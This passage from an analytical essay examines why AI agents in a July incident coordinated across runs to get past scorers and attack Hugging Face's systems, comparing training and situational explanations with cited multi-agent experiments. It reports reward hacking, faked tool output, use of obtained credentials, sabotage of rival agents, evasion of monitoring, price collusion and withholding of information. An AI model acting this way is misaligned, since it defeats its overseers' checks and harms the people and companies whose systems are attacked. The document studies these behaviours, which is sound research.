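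Such an agent would not need to value its peers' success or think of its action as a sacrifice. This hypothesis explains goal adoption more directly than the group-reward hypothesis, because following an instruction often means taking up the aim behind it. It holds only if OpenAI updated the subagents' weights, so it would not apply to a design like Kimi's, where only the orchestrator is trained.

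Defenders of the group-reward hypothesis fairly object that subagents have no answer of their own to submit and so never practise giving one up, though they never practise protecting one either. A more serious difficulty is that OpenAI says its agents are meant to work in isolation in most training and evaluation settings. If the same model spent most of its training earning scores alone, a habit of obeying peers would have to be stronger than a well-practised habit of finishing its own task.

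### A test between the two hypotheses

The hypotheses differ over what would lead an agent to sacrifice its own result. A group reward would teach it to act on its own estimate of how much the group would gain, while subagent training would teach it to act on instructions and pressure from whoever gives the orders.

| Situation | Group-reward hypothesis | Instruction-following hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
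| The group would gain a lot, and nobody has asked | Sacrifices its result | Continues its own task |
| The group would gain little, and a coordinator insists | Continues its own task | Sacrifices its result |
| The group would gain a lot, and a coordinator insists | Sacrifices its result | Sacrifices its result |
| The group would gain little, and nobody has asked | Continues its own task | Continues its own task |

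Many of the known sacrifices involved both a large expected benefit and a request, and in such cases the predictions agree. In some experiments, agents volunteered to take down their own target programs, hoping that the system would replace the programs with easier versions. An agent whose target did not come back would almost certainly fail its task. Recruiters pressured agents to volunteer and also argued that the results would help hundreds of others, so an agent that agreed might have been responding to the pressure or to the argument.

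The motives are hard to separate in the case of KAM1196A, the agent that tried to put off its promised experiment by two hours. *Liquid Intelligence* quotes its reasoning when it first agreed: "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." This is close to what the instruction-following hypothesis predicts. But an agent that was only obedient would not have tried to delay, and KAM1196A later justified going ahead by comparing its own loss with the total gain. A second message from a peer prompted that comparison, so its final decision also came after pressure.

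Agents helped each other unprompted, which favours the group-reward hypothesis. Even a proponent of the instruction-following hypothesis accepts that agents started the earliest schemes for sending out scoring information on their own initiative and gave altruistic reasons. OpenAI quotes another agent that considered researching a bug for a peer and noted, "But our task doesn't benefit." The agent then reasoned that the collective might find a general method if somebody freed up the time. It was considering the group's gain, although a general method could also have helped the agent itself.

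The way agents distributed risk also supports this view. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. When an agent, DUPB, asked about using a new method to fake the output of its tools, the method's developers advised it to wait. DUPB had not yet seen the reverse-engineered flag, so they believed it could still pass, and they told it that its clean score was more valuable than the test. A team trying to maximise its total score would also give dangerous experiments to the members with the least to lose. But agents with nothing to lose are easier to persuade, so the recruiters' choices are weaker evidence than the advice to DUPB.

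Agent 49903 also estimated the drawbacks and benefits before it decided to cancel its experiment. The decision is weaker evidence for this view than it looks, because an agent trained only to protect its own score would have cancelled too. Agent 49903's earlier willingness to take some risk for the group is what needs explaining.

The strongest evidence for the instruction-following hypothesis is that the agent that had decided not to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems changed its mind when a peer posted "GO". The message contained no new estimate of how much the group would gain, so a group reward explains the reversal poorly. However, the agent only gave up a restriction on its behaviour and did not sacrifice its chance of passing the test.

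On this evidence, the agents that made sacrifices seem to have weighed the group's gain at least some of the time, while some agents treated a peer's approval as authority to act. Both hypotheses could therefore be partly right, since a developer can train the same weights on several kinds of reward. The record has no clear case like the table's second row, in which an agent gave up a result it expected to keep because a peer insisted, even though it believed the group would gain little.

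### What OpenAI has not disclosed

Both hypotheses depend on details of the rewards that OpenAI has not disclosed, but the group-reward hypothesis assumes more. Anderson notes that public information shows only subagent training. Such training is enough for the instruction-following hypothesis if it updates the subagents' weights. The group-reward hypothesis requires agents that answer separately and receive a pooled score, a setup OpenAI has never described for its language models.

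Critics of the group-reward hypothesis add that developers usually score each attempt on its own answer. That is a reason to give a group reward a low initial probability, but not to rule it out. OpenAI's statement that collaboration was "beneficial" in training fits either hypothesis. The agents' behaviour can't confirm a group reward by itself, because it would be circular to infer the reward from the sacrifices and then use it to explain them.

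### From one shared task to many separate ones

OpenAI says it trains agents to communicate about the same task, but in July the agents had different tasks and different answers to submit. An agent that has learned to help a partner finish a shared report may not have learned to help a stranger with an unrelated one. Both hypotheses therefore need the trained behaviour to carry over to agents with separate tasks as well as to a new channel.

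The agents' situation was closer to multi-agent training than it sounds, because searching for a general way past the scorer resembled work on a shared task. Some agents also had identical ExploitGym tasks and formed what they called "exact task teams". Much of the cooperation therefore required little more than using a familiar skill through an unfamiliar channel. This does not explain why agents that had already finished helped others, since they no longer needed a general method.

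OpenAI's findings from training also suggest that agents had extended their cooperation from shared tasks to separate ones well before July. In the example message OpenAI gives, an agent offers the answer to one question and asks for the answer to another. If this is representative, IM1 could have moved from official teamwork to trading answers across tasks during training, and only later to the July message board. An individual reward would have reinforced each successful trade. The objection then applies mainly to how the first trades began.

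### A small test of cooperation between copies

*Liquid Intelligence* challenges this view more directly. It argues that if OpenAI had trained newer models for group work, they should be more willing than older ones to cooperate with copies of themselves. The author tested this with a public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to put into a common pot that is then multiplied and divided equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping its own money. GPT-5.6 Sol played almost the same way as GPT-4.1-nano, a much older and smaller OpenAI model.

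This is some evidence against GPT-5.6 Sol having a general disposition to cooperate. It is much weaker evidence about the July agents, most of which ran on IM1. The author calls the experiment a "mini study" and gives no figures for the size of the difference or the number of games. A game about dividing money is also very different from a long technical task in which one agent is stuck and another has useful information. A model could have learned to seek help, share findings or accept assignments on such tasks without becoming more generous in a public goods game.

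## The view that ordinary training and the situation are enough

OpenAI has not described a version of IM1 trained without any group work, so nobody outside the company can say directly how such a model would have behaved in July. But much of what the agents did can be explained without group training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on individual scores could have taught them to cheat and to persist, and being stuck on similar impossible tasks could have made cooperation worthwhile for each of them. Other proposed explanations are that the agents cooperated because they were copies of one model, took on the identity of a swarm, or imitated human groups. Several of these could be true at once, and none rules out that multi-agent training contributed.

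### Rewarded cheating and persistence

A model can learn to cheat without interacting with another agent. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives two examples from the training of the models involved. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a flaw that let it write files where the library was stored, copied the original into its answer and received a positive reward. Another had to publish a post on a test social media site with a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had full control over the machine, used this to change the time and was also rewarded.

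The social media task could not be completed as intended, and OpenAI says faults in its infrastructure make such tasks hard to eliminate from large training runs. A model trained on broken tasks learns to persist. If it stops in three attempts when the expected tools fail, but in a fourth breaks into something and succeeds, training makes it more likely to break in and less likely to stop.

OpenAI's monitors showed that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common during a training run that contributed to IM1. In the ExploitGym tests, agents that spent more reasoning effort were also more likely to use the message board. Both findings fit the view that individual rewards had taught the model to keep searching when stuck, but they do not isolate the effect of those rewards. OpenAI says it turned off communication between agents in "many" of the environments in these training experiments,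 so it is unclear how many of the others involved group work.

An agent that searches widely when stuck will find shared systems whether or not it is looking for other agents. It may also have its own use for them. For example, agents left notes to themselves, and these often became unauthorised channels. An agent could therefore open such a channel without any interest in other agents.

### Why sharing could pay each agent

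Suppose two agents are stuck, and exactly one of twenty possible tricks would get them both past the scorer. Each has time to test five. An agent working alone has a 25% chance of finding the trick. If both choose their tests at random and announce any success, each agent's chance of learning the trick rises to about 44%. If they also tell each other which tricks they are testing, they can avoid repeats and raise the chance to 50%. An agent that pursues only its own score therefore gains by looking for others, reading their messages and reporting its own failures.

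OpenAI similarly says that the board gave agents "powerful incentives to communicate". They could store notes there, build on one another's discoveries and combine the computing power of separate runs. This explains why agents sought contact and divided the work. It also explains much of the attack on Hugging Face, since nearly all the sampled agents that joined hoped to learn about the scorer.

It does not explain why an agent that had found the working trick would announce it. One possible reason, which a commenter on *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, an essay about the incident, suggests, is that agents helped others with their goals in the hope of getting help with their own. Explicit trades were rare on the board, but an agent might still expect useful posts to bring it faster replies.

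Reciprocity can't explain help that the agent expected to bring no return. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that considered whether a peer's success would improve its own score. It reasoned that helping would be altruistic and that it had a large budget to spare. Helping therefore required little sacrifice, but self-interest doesn't explain why the agent helped.

### Agents that gave up their own score

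Sacrifice is the hardest behaviour for this view to explain, because an individual reward should discourage it. The usual reply is that many of the agents believed their own runs were already lost. In one case that Wijk and colleagues report, a coordinator approved a dangerous experiment only if the agent running it would accept "permadeath", the permanent loss of its target program. The agent had already seen the flag and expected the scorer to reject anything it submitted. It reasoned that it could not repair its own position and that the team wanted the test, so it went ahead.

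An agent with no chance of passing a task loses no reward by helping others. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt scores zero, so ordinary training would not discourage such an agent from spending its last hours helping a stranger. Individual rewards would therefore leave any existing inclination to help intact in the situation that most agents on the board thought they were in.

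This view is a good answer to the claim that only a group reward could have produced the sacrifices. It also predicts that agents will protect their results when they think they can still pass, as agent 49903 did when it removed its experiment shortly before submitting.

The case of an agent called EARLY[big] fits less well. It had a very large budget left when peers asked it to end its run early for an experiment on the scorer. Although it had seen the flag, it worried that it would be giving up its chance. Other agents urged it to sacrifice its final answer immediately, and it eventually agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." The investigators could not determine how the experiment went. The word "maybe" leaves open that the agent thought it had a small chance of passing, in which case it would need some reason to give that chance up. The agent also settled on this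 low estimate only after its peers had pressed it.

Some of the agents that arranged to send scoring information to the board also considered what would happen if they succeeded. One noted that its task would end if its exploit worked, so the information would be of no use to it, but it still decided to add the script that would send it. The script could have spoiled the agent's own result. Ordinary tasks probably offered few chances to take such a risk for a peer, so training may never have discouraged it. But that doesn't explain why the agents were willing to help in the first place.

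### Cooperation between copies

About 95% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model, and some commentators think this alone could make cooperation rational. The public goods game that Long and Teplica used in *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) shows why. Each of two players receives 10 points per round, and whatever they put into the common pot grows by a factor of 1.6 before they split it. Each player ends the round with 16 points if both contribute everything, but only 10 if both keep everything.

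A player ends up 2 points better off by keeping all its points than by contributing them all, whatever the other player does. A selfish player facing a stranger should therefore keep them. But a player facing an exact copy might reason that both will make the same choice. If so, each gets 16 points if they contribute everything and 10 if they keep everything, so even a selfish player should contribute.

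Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3, in 20-round games. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing against itself. They also told it to prioritise collective welfare, told it to prioritise its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction, and ran 100 games for each combination. The first experiment reminded the models of their opponent's identity every round and asked for their reasoning. Sonnet 4 occasionally remarked on the reminders, so the second experiment dropped them, reworded the instructions and asked only for a number.

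The table shows how the average contribution per round changed when a model thought it was playing itself. Each range covers the three instructions its opponent could receive.

| Model and its instruction | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, collective | −2.3 to −2.0 | −1.0 to −0.3 |
| GPT-4o, selfish | +1.2 to +3.0 | −0.9 to +0.1 |
| Sonnet 4, collective | −0.5 to +0.3 | −1.3 to −0.3 |
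| Sonnet 4, selfish | +3.0 to +3.9 | −0.3 to +0.5 |
| Llama 4, collective | −1.1 to +2.6 | +0.3 to +0.5 |
| Llama 4, selfish | −1.8 to +2.0 | −0.5 to −0.3 |
| Qwen3, collective | −3.4 to −2.3 | −0.5 to −0.1 |
| Qwen3, selfish | +2.6 to +4.2 | −0.6 to +0.2 |

In the first experiment, three of the four models became more generous under selfish instructions when told they were playing against themselves, as the argument about copies predicts. But under collective instructions, GPT-4o and Qwen3 became less generous when told this, contrary to the argument. Long and Teplica suggest that the models may have been wary of an opponent as capable as themselves. In the second experiment, nearly all the differences shrank to less than a point and some changed direction, so the wording and format seem to matter at least as much as the opponent's supposed identity.

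A third experiment is closer to the July incident because it used real copies. Four copies of one model played together, with 50 games for each combination of instructions and the opponent they were told they faced. Under collective instructions, Sonnet 4 contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more when told it was playing itself, and Llama 4 up to 1.5 points more. Under selfish instructions, being told this raised Qwen3's contributions by up to 2.5 points but lowered Llama 4's. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Models can therefore cooperate more when they are told they face copies, but not reliably.

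The essayist who compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-4.1-nano in a public goods game also claims to have replicated Long and Teplica's results on GPT-5.6 Sol, but describes those results inconsistently. The essayist writes that models do not cooperate more with copies, then that knowing they face themselves strongly increases cooperation, and then treats the finding as evidence against the copy explanation. The essayist probably left out a "not". Neither version matches Long and Teplica's mixed results. The replication adds little because the essay gives no figures.

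If the July agents reasoned this way, that would explain why they shared discoveries freely and why some took risks for others, but not why they accepted orders. It also would not easily explain why some agents helped just before submitting, when nothing their peers did afterwards could benefit them. Such an agent would have to follow a rule it wanted every copy to follow, even after the rule had stopped being useful to it. There is little sign that agents thought in these terms. Wijk and colleagues tallied the agents' reasons for joining the attack, and their categories include helping peers and returning favours but not being copies of the same model.

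### Acting as a swarm

The agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", and *When Models Identify as a Swarm* proposes that these words affected what they did. The essay draws on work by Douglas and colleagues, which it describes as showing that a language model can identify with its weights, its persona or a single run, that a conversation can change which of these it identifies with, and that this affects its behaviour. An agent that reads messages addressed to a swarm might come to see itself as a member, write like one and so influence the next agent that reads its messages. It might then do what it expects a member to do, such as accepting tasks, copying others' methods and putting the group first.

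The evidence for this is thin. The essay relies on a few lines that OpenAI selected for its Black Hat presentation. In them, agents write of "other agents" when they first make contact and of a "swarm" later. The essay suggests checking the full record to see whether the language became more collective over time, and whether agents that used more collective language also deferred more to the group.

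Some of the transcripts suggest that agents did not need to be persuaded gradually. Wijk and colleagues quote one that, on finding the board, marvelled at a "huge distributed agent swarm" and immediately considered joining one of its projects. Thinking of it as a "swarm" may have made the agent more inclined to join, or the word may just have fairly described what it saw.

There is better evidence that agents adopted the board's rules. One agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service reasoned that there were no holds on them and that nothing on the board prohibited using them outside Hugging Face, so it was free to find out what they gave access to. It took the limits on its behaviour from the group, although OpenAI's instructions had already set them. Other conventions spread because they were useful, which an agent could see without feeling like a member of a swarm. For example,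 one agent copied a peer's idea of a personal inbox to make its messages easier to find among thousands of others.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) show that a group label can have some effect by itself. They gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven peers. With no group labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 16.4% when a sentence in the prompt assigned the model and its peers to the same meaningless colour group, and fell to 4.2% when the peers were in the other group.

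The increase of about three points is real but small. In a similar 1990 experiment with people, which Soffer and colleagues cite, sharing a group with the majority raised conformity from 32% to 58%. An identity built over days of messages might have a stronger effect than one sentence in a prompt, but Soffer and colleagues did not test that.

Swarm identity could explain why agents deferred to coordinators and considered the group's interests, but it can't explain the founder's first request for help, because there was no swarm to identify with yet. It also isn't fully separate from multi-agent training as an explanation, since the essay suggests that training as subagents might have made the models more inclined to adopt a collective identity.

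### Imitating human groups

In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict enormous amounts of mostly human writing, which is full of teams, crowds and people who go along with them. Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models to Hack* compares the agents to people swept up in a mob, who justify their actions on the grounds that others are doing the same. The agent that continued the attack partly because its peers were doing so fits this description well, as do the agents that talked about fairness and keeping promises.

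Several recent experiments confirm that models conform, although the decisions tested were much simpler than those the July agents made. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), each model answered a question alone and then again after learning that several peers agreed on a different answer. The models that abandoned their answers mostly switched to the group's answer instead of spreading across the other options, so the peers did more than make them unsure. The paper also points out that a model that never yields to its peers never accepts a correction from them, so some willingness to yield is useful.

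Models may also conform when their peers have no better information. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, asked six models to vote on whether a room should display a banana or an apple. In the prompt, the model privately preferred one fruit and others preferred the alternative. Four models switched more often when the group could see their names beside their votes than when the ballot was anonymous. Five switched more often when the prompt added that the vote would affect how others evaluated them. Since neither fruit was correct, these increases look more like a response to social pressure than an attempt to be accurate.

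The size of a group seems to matter less than how far its answer is from the model's own. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested conformed, but mainly when the peers' answer was close to theirs. Ten peers often had no more influence than five. This suggests that a few agents could lead a model far from its original position through a series of small, plausible steps. The July agents' behavior is consistent with this, since they went from asking for ideas to sharing answers, using other people's credentials and attacking a company, with each step building on the one before. However, the experiment did not involve increasingly harmful actions.

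Another result from Soffer and colleagues may help explain why the few agents that objected had so little influence. Adding one peer from the model's own group who gave the correct answer barely changed how often the model followed the majority (16.4%, versus 16.7% without one). In the classic human experiments, one correct peer reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%.

But when the models reasoned before answering, conformity without group labels fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and the effect of sharing a group with the majority was no longer statistically significant. The July agents reasoned at great length. If reasoning had the same effect on them, their peers would have swayed them less than the experiments that ask only for an answer suggest.

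It is also unclear how much of the measured conformity is social. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) argues that most of it does not depend on a speaker. If that is right, a model may give weight to an answer just because it appears in the prompt.

These experiments measure changes in answers and votes. Adopting another agent's goal is a larger step, because the agent has to keep choosing new actions to pursue it. The experiments also don't show that conformity comes from pretraining. A model could have learned to yield later, when developers trained it to be agreeable and follow instructions. To find out, researchers would have to compare a model straight after pretraining with the same model after each later stage of training.

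Imitation of human groups could also explain many different behaviors, because human writing contains free-riders, informers and people who refuse to go along with a crowd, as well as loyal team members. The agents rarely refused, and the investigators found no free-riding and no attempt to alert a human. Something must have made the agents imitate some kinds of people and not others. The setting could have done this by surrounding them with cooperative messages and giving them no obvious person to alert, but later training could also have done it.

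Alex Mallen, a Redwood Research researcher who did not work on the investigation, told Gizmodo that the agents' altruism surprised him and that he would not have expected it a year earlier. Models had learned from human writing long before then, so if their altruism is new, pretraining can't fully explain it. However, older models rarely had days to work or hundreds of peers to talk to, so they may have had the same altruism but little chance to show it.

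### Agents without firm boundaries

The essayist who tested GPT-5.6 Sol attributes the agents' behavior to a weak sense of where one agent ended and another began. When an agent succeeds, the reward changes the underlying model, which may later run as any number of other agents. Nothing in this process requires the model to learn a firm distinction between itself and others. An agent that finds another's message may therefore continue from it as if it were its own work, unless the message conflicts with what it is doing. The essayist rejects the idea that the agents were simply altruistic, because they showed no similar concern for the people running OpenAI.

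This would explain why agents joined projects with so little deliberation, and why one treated "GO" from a peer as permission. If the agents did not firmly distinguish themselves from the group, giving up one run for the others would seem like a small sacrifice. The essayist presents the idea as a hypothesis.

The transcripts contain much evidence against it. Agents often noted that an action would help a peer but not themselves, and EARLY[big] hesitated because it might lose its own chance. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had written them. Wijk and colleagues counted at least 19 agents that published keys for this purpose and 429 signed messages. These agents could clearly tell themselves apart from their peers, although they may still have given a peer's goals more weight than their instructions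 allowed.

The essay argues against multi-agent training on the grounds that GPT-5.6 Sol barely differed from GPT-4.1-nano in a public goods game. The game also bears on the essay's own hypothesis, because a model that hardly distinguishes itself from its copies should put all its money in the pot. The essay does not report how much either model contributed. Even a low contribution would not rule out the hypothesis, because the rules separate the players so explicitly that the tendency might not show.

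## Whether the behaviour follows the model or the setting

If training made the July agents cooperate, models with different training should behave differently in the same situation. If the situation made them cooperate, the same model should behave differently when the situation changes. Both could be true, since a trained habit may appear only in some settings. Even when two models behave differently, it can be hard to tell which part of their training caused the difference, because models from different developers, or even different generations, rarely differ in only one way.

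### Claude agents with contradictory instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several tests that put different Claude models in the same situation. In one, three copies of a model had to rewrite the same Python program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. The program ran on a machine all three could access, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 groups per model and watched each group for four hours.

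Every model soon assumed that the other agents were deliberately obstructing it and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that its rival's monitoring software would leave it alone.

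How the conflict ended depended heavily on the model. Most groups running Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of groups reached a truce, often after the agents had apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. The task and the machines were the same each time, so the difference must come from the models. But the newer models are more capable and were trained differently in many respects, so group training is only one possible reason. Greater capability does not fully explain the difference either, because the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace.

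Some Mythos 5 groups settled the matter with a contest to see which language made the program perform best. In one group, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set, following an agreement among peers instead. This is close to the goal adoption that OpenAI reported among the July agents.

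The incentives were very different, though. Only one of the three agents could succeed at its task, so each had a reason to fight. In July, a way to get past the scorer would have helped every agent that learned of it.

### Claude agents with a reason to cooperate

Claude agents worked together much more readily when Anthropic asked them to. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. It also gave them a shared forum and asked them to review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code.

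The 45 agents found 266 flaws when running on Mythos Preview and 41 when running on Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview agents working independently found 21, but used only 6.5 million tokens, while the group used 27 million. About half of the group's findings came from parts of the projects where the independent agents had not been told to look. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in flaws found per token when counting only the parts that both searched. However, the group built its own tools, its members specialised in different kinds of flaw, and the group and the independent agents had only 12 findings in common.

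This shows that Claude agents can use a shared forum productively, but they were given the forum and told to use it. It is weak evidence about whether they would look for other agents when told to work alone.

In a harder test, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game together. Anthropic varied the instructions as well as the model. Some groups were told only to form teams, some were given a list of roles, and some had a chief executive whose assignments the others were told to follow. Results varied greatly between models but little between instructions. At 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code and merged only a small proportion of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents both shared files and merged most of their changes.

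Here the behaviour followed the model more than the setting. But Anthropic changed only how the agents were told to organise themselves and kept the instruction to work together, so a larger change to the setting might have mattered more.

Models also differed in how well they judged what their peers told them. In one test, an agent chose between routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. In another test, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models only 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Trusting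 peers less would help on the first test but could hurt on the second, so Mythos 5's results suggest that it is better at judging what peers say, not just more suspicious of them.

Claude agents also cooperated without being told to when cooperation was profitable for each of them. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a market, each with the same costs and the goal of maximising its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without one still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. A price agreement benefits every seller, whereas the rewriting task could have only one winner. Together, the two tests suggest that whether Claude agents collude or fight depends heavily on what each stands to gain.

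### Models that withhold help when it is free

In July, most of the help on the message board took the helper very little effort. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether models help when helping has no downside for them. Ten copies of one model played 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could request and send any number of pieces without penalty, and a sender kept its own copy. Every agent was instructed to maximise the revenue of the whole system and cooperate with the others.

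Sending information did not change the sender's revenue, so a purely selfish agent would have no reason to send it or withhold it. An agent that followed its instruction would send whatever a peer asked for. A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and submitting each task as soon as it was finished.

A poor result could mean that agents withheld information or that they were bad at asking for it. To separate these, Yadav and colleagues ran one version in which software made all the requests, leaving the model to decide whether to answer, and another in which software answered every request, leaving the model to ask. They also tested a bonus for each piece sent, worth 10% of the value of a task. The first three columns of figures give completed tasks as a percentage of the program's 204:

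| Model | Normal game | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests | Change in tasks with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | +190.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | +19.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | +74.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | +20.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | +46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | −4.7% |
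| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | +9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | +1.1% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work, since it reached 95% when software answered its requests, but its copies often failed to help one another. Its written reasoning suggests that this was deliberate. About 39% of o3's private notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game did not require bargaining.

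When software made the requests, all four OpenAI models did worse than all four models from other developers. This is a large difference between models under identical rules. It is also the opposite of what the July incident would suggest, if that incident shows that OpenAI's models are unusually cooperative. The four OpenAI models are older than the July agents, which shared information freely without any instruction to help. OpenAI's training may have changed in the meantime, possibly to include more group training. But the July agents were also more capable, had much longer to work and were stuck on tasks where a peer's findings could help them.

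In the same experiment, a model's performance could change a lot with its setting, even though its weights stayed the same. The bonus raised o3's total from about 34 completed tasks to about 100. Explicitly telling agents to request what they need, send what others request and submit promptly nearly doubled GPT-5-mini's total. Hiding other agents' revenues, public messages and an agent's own earlier notes more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's total but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%.

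One result suggests that withholding may not be a fixed trait. In the normal game, where copies of the model made the requests, o3-mini answered about 95% of them truthfully and reached half of the maximum. When software made the requests instead, its result fell to 17%, which Yadav and colleagues attribute to withholding. The large number of automatic requests may have changed how the model behaved, so the two versions of the game may not measure exactly the same willingness to help. The sample was also small, with five runs per model and condition.

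### Many models in one shared setting

The AI Village, a long-running public project, is a looser comparison. It runs 27 agents, each on a different model, and gives them internet access, a group chat and shared goals, some of them impossible. Its operators compared their observations with OpenAI's account of July and found many of the same patterns. Agents appointed themselves leaders, divided up work without instructions, left notes for future agents and accepted tasks from one another for no clear reason. Last year, agents from every developer helped one another when they were supposed to compete to sell merchandise.

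These developers probably train their models differently, so the similarities support the view that persistent agents with a common channel will organise themselves however they were trained. However, the group chat is built into the Village, and agents don't have to break a rule to use it. The Village therefore provides little evidence about why an isolated agent would look for a way to reach others.

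Village agents also differ from the July agents. The operators have not seen Village agents try desperate or forbidden strategies when faced with impossible goals, such as reducing global poverty. The operators suggest that this is because nobody rewards or selects these agents for reaching their goals, and the agents probably know it. They also have not noticed agents dropping a stated goal to gather resources for the group, as some July agents did, though they have not examined all their records. Village agents run with cybersecurity safeguards and have an address for contacting the operators, which could also affect their behaviour.

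Individual models also behave differently in the Village. DeepSeek-V3.2 tries hardest to direct the others, while GPT-5.6 Sol currently tries least. But each model has only one agent, with its own long history, so these differences may not come from the models. The operators also chose their examples after reading about July, and they acknowledge the benefit of hindsight.

### The argument that Claude lacks the training

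Some commentators cite Anthropic's experiments as evidence that OpenAI's group training caused the July cooperation. They argue that Claude agents fought or worked separately, while OpenAI's agents formed a large and fairly effective team, because only OpenAI's models had group training.

The argument depends on Anthropic not training Claude to work in groups, which Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied in its published material. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents much as OpenAI does, and notes that confirming this would help show how readily the behaviour emerges under different kinds of training. If Anderson is right, Claude's behaviour would not show how a model behaves without multi-agent training.

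The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of its incentives. Claude agents fought when their instructions meant that only one of them could succeed. They colluded on prices when all of them could profit, and they shared findings when Anthropic asked them to search for flaws together. A fair comparison would give Claude and OpenAI's models the same task and the same reasons to cooperate.

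There is also evidence that Claude agents cooperate without permission. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos 5 agents used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. They also used accounts that other agents had created on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Anderson considers this less serious than the July incident, and it seems to have been much smaller, but it still shows that agents from another developer can find one another through systems meant for something else.

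Mythos 5 may have had group training, so its behaviour doesn't show that such training is unnecessary. But the claim that Claude lacks this behaviour is wrong for at least Mythos 5. Nobody outside Anthropic knows enough about its training to explain the remaining differences.

### One model under different instructions

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt, neither of which the July agents had.

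The weights stay the same in such a comparison, so the difference comes from the setting. The word "can" suggests that the reduction was not always this large, and OpenAI does not say how much the harness and the prompt each contributed. The test also measures intrusion rather than cooperation. An agent that no longer breaks into shared systems has fewer ways to reach its peers, but it might be just as willing to work with them if it found a way.

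A test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, isolates the effect of wording more clearly. AISI placed Astra in simulated security challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs, about one-thirtieth of the rate. Like the ChatGPT result, this concerns whether a single agent respects limits and does not directly show how it treats peers.

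Neither result is strong evidence against training as a cause. A model could learn during group training to look for partners and still do so only when nothing in its instructions discourages it. The results do show that training did not make these models attack in every setting. They also show that it is risky to predict a model's behaviour in a product from its behaviour in an evaluation with fewer restrictions.

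### Whether further training can correct it

OpenAI's tests of Astra give the first public evidence on whether training can reduce the behaviour. But they may not show the effect of the multi-agent environments OpenAI announced in August to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, because OpenAI does not name those environments when it describes how it aligned Astra. It does mention worked examples of its behavioural principles, common sense in agentic settings, and resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside content. It also says that training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across many other tasks.

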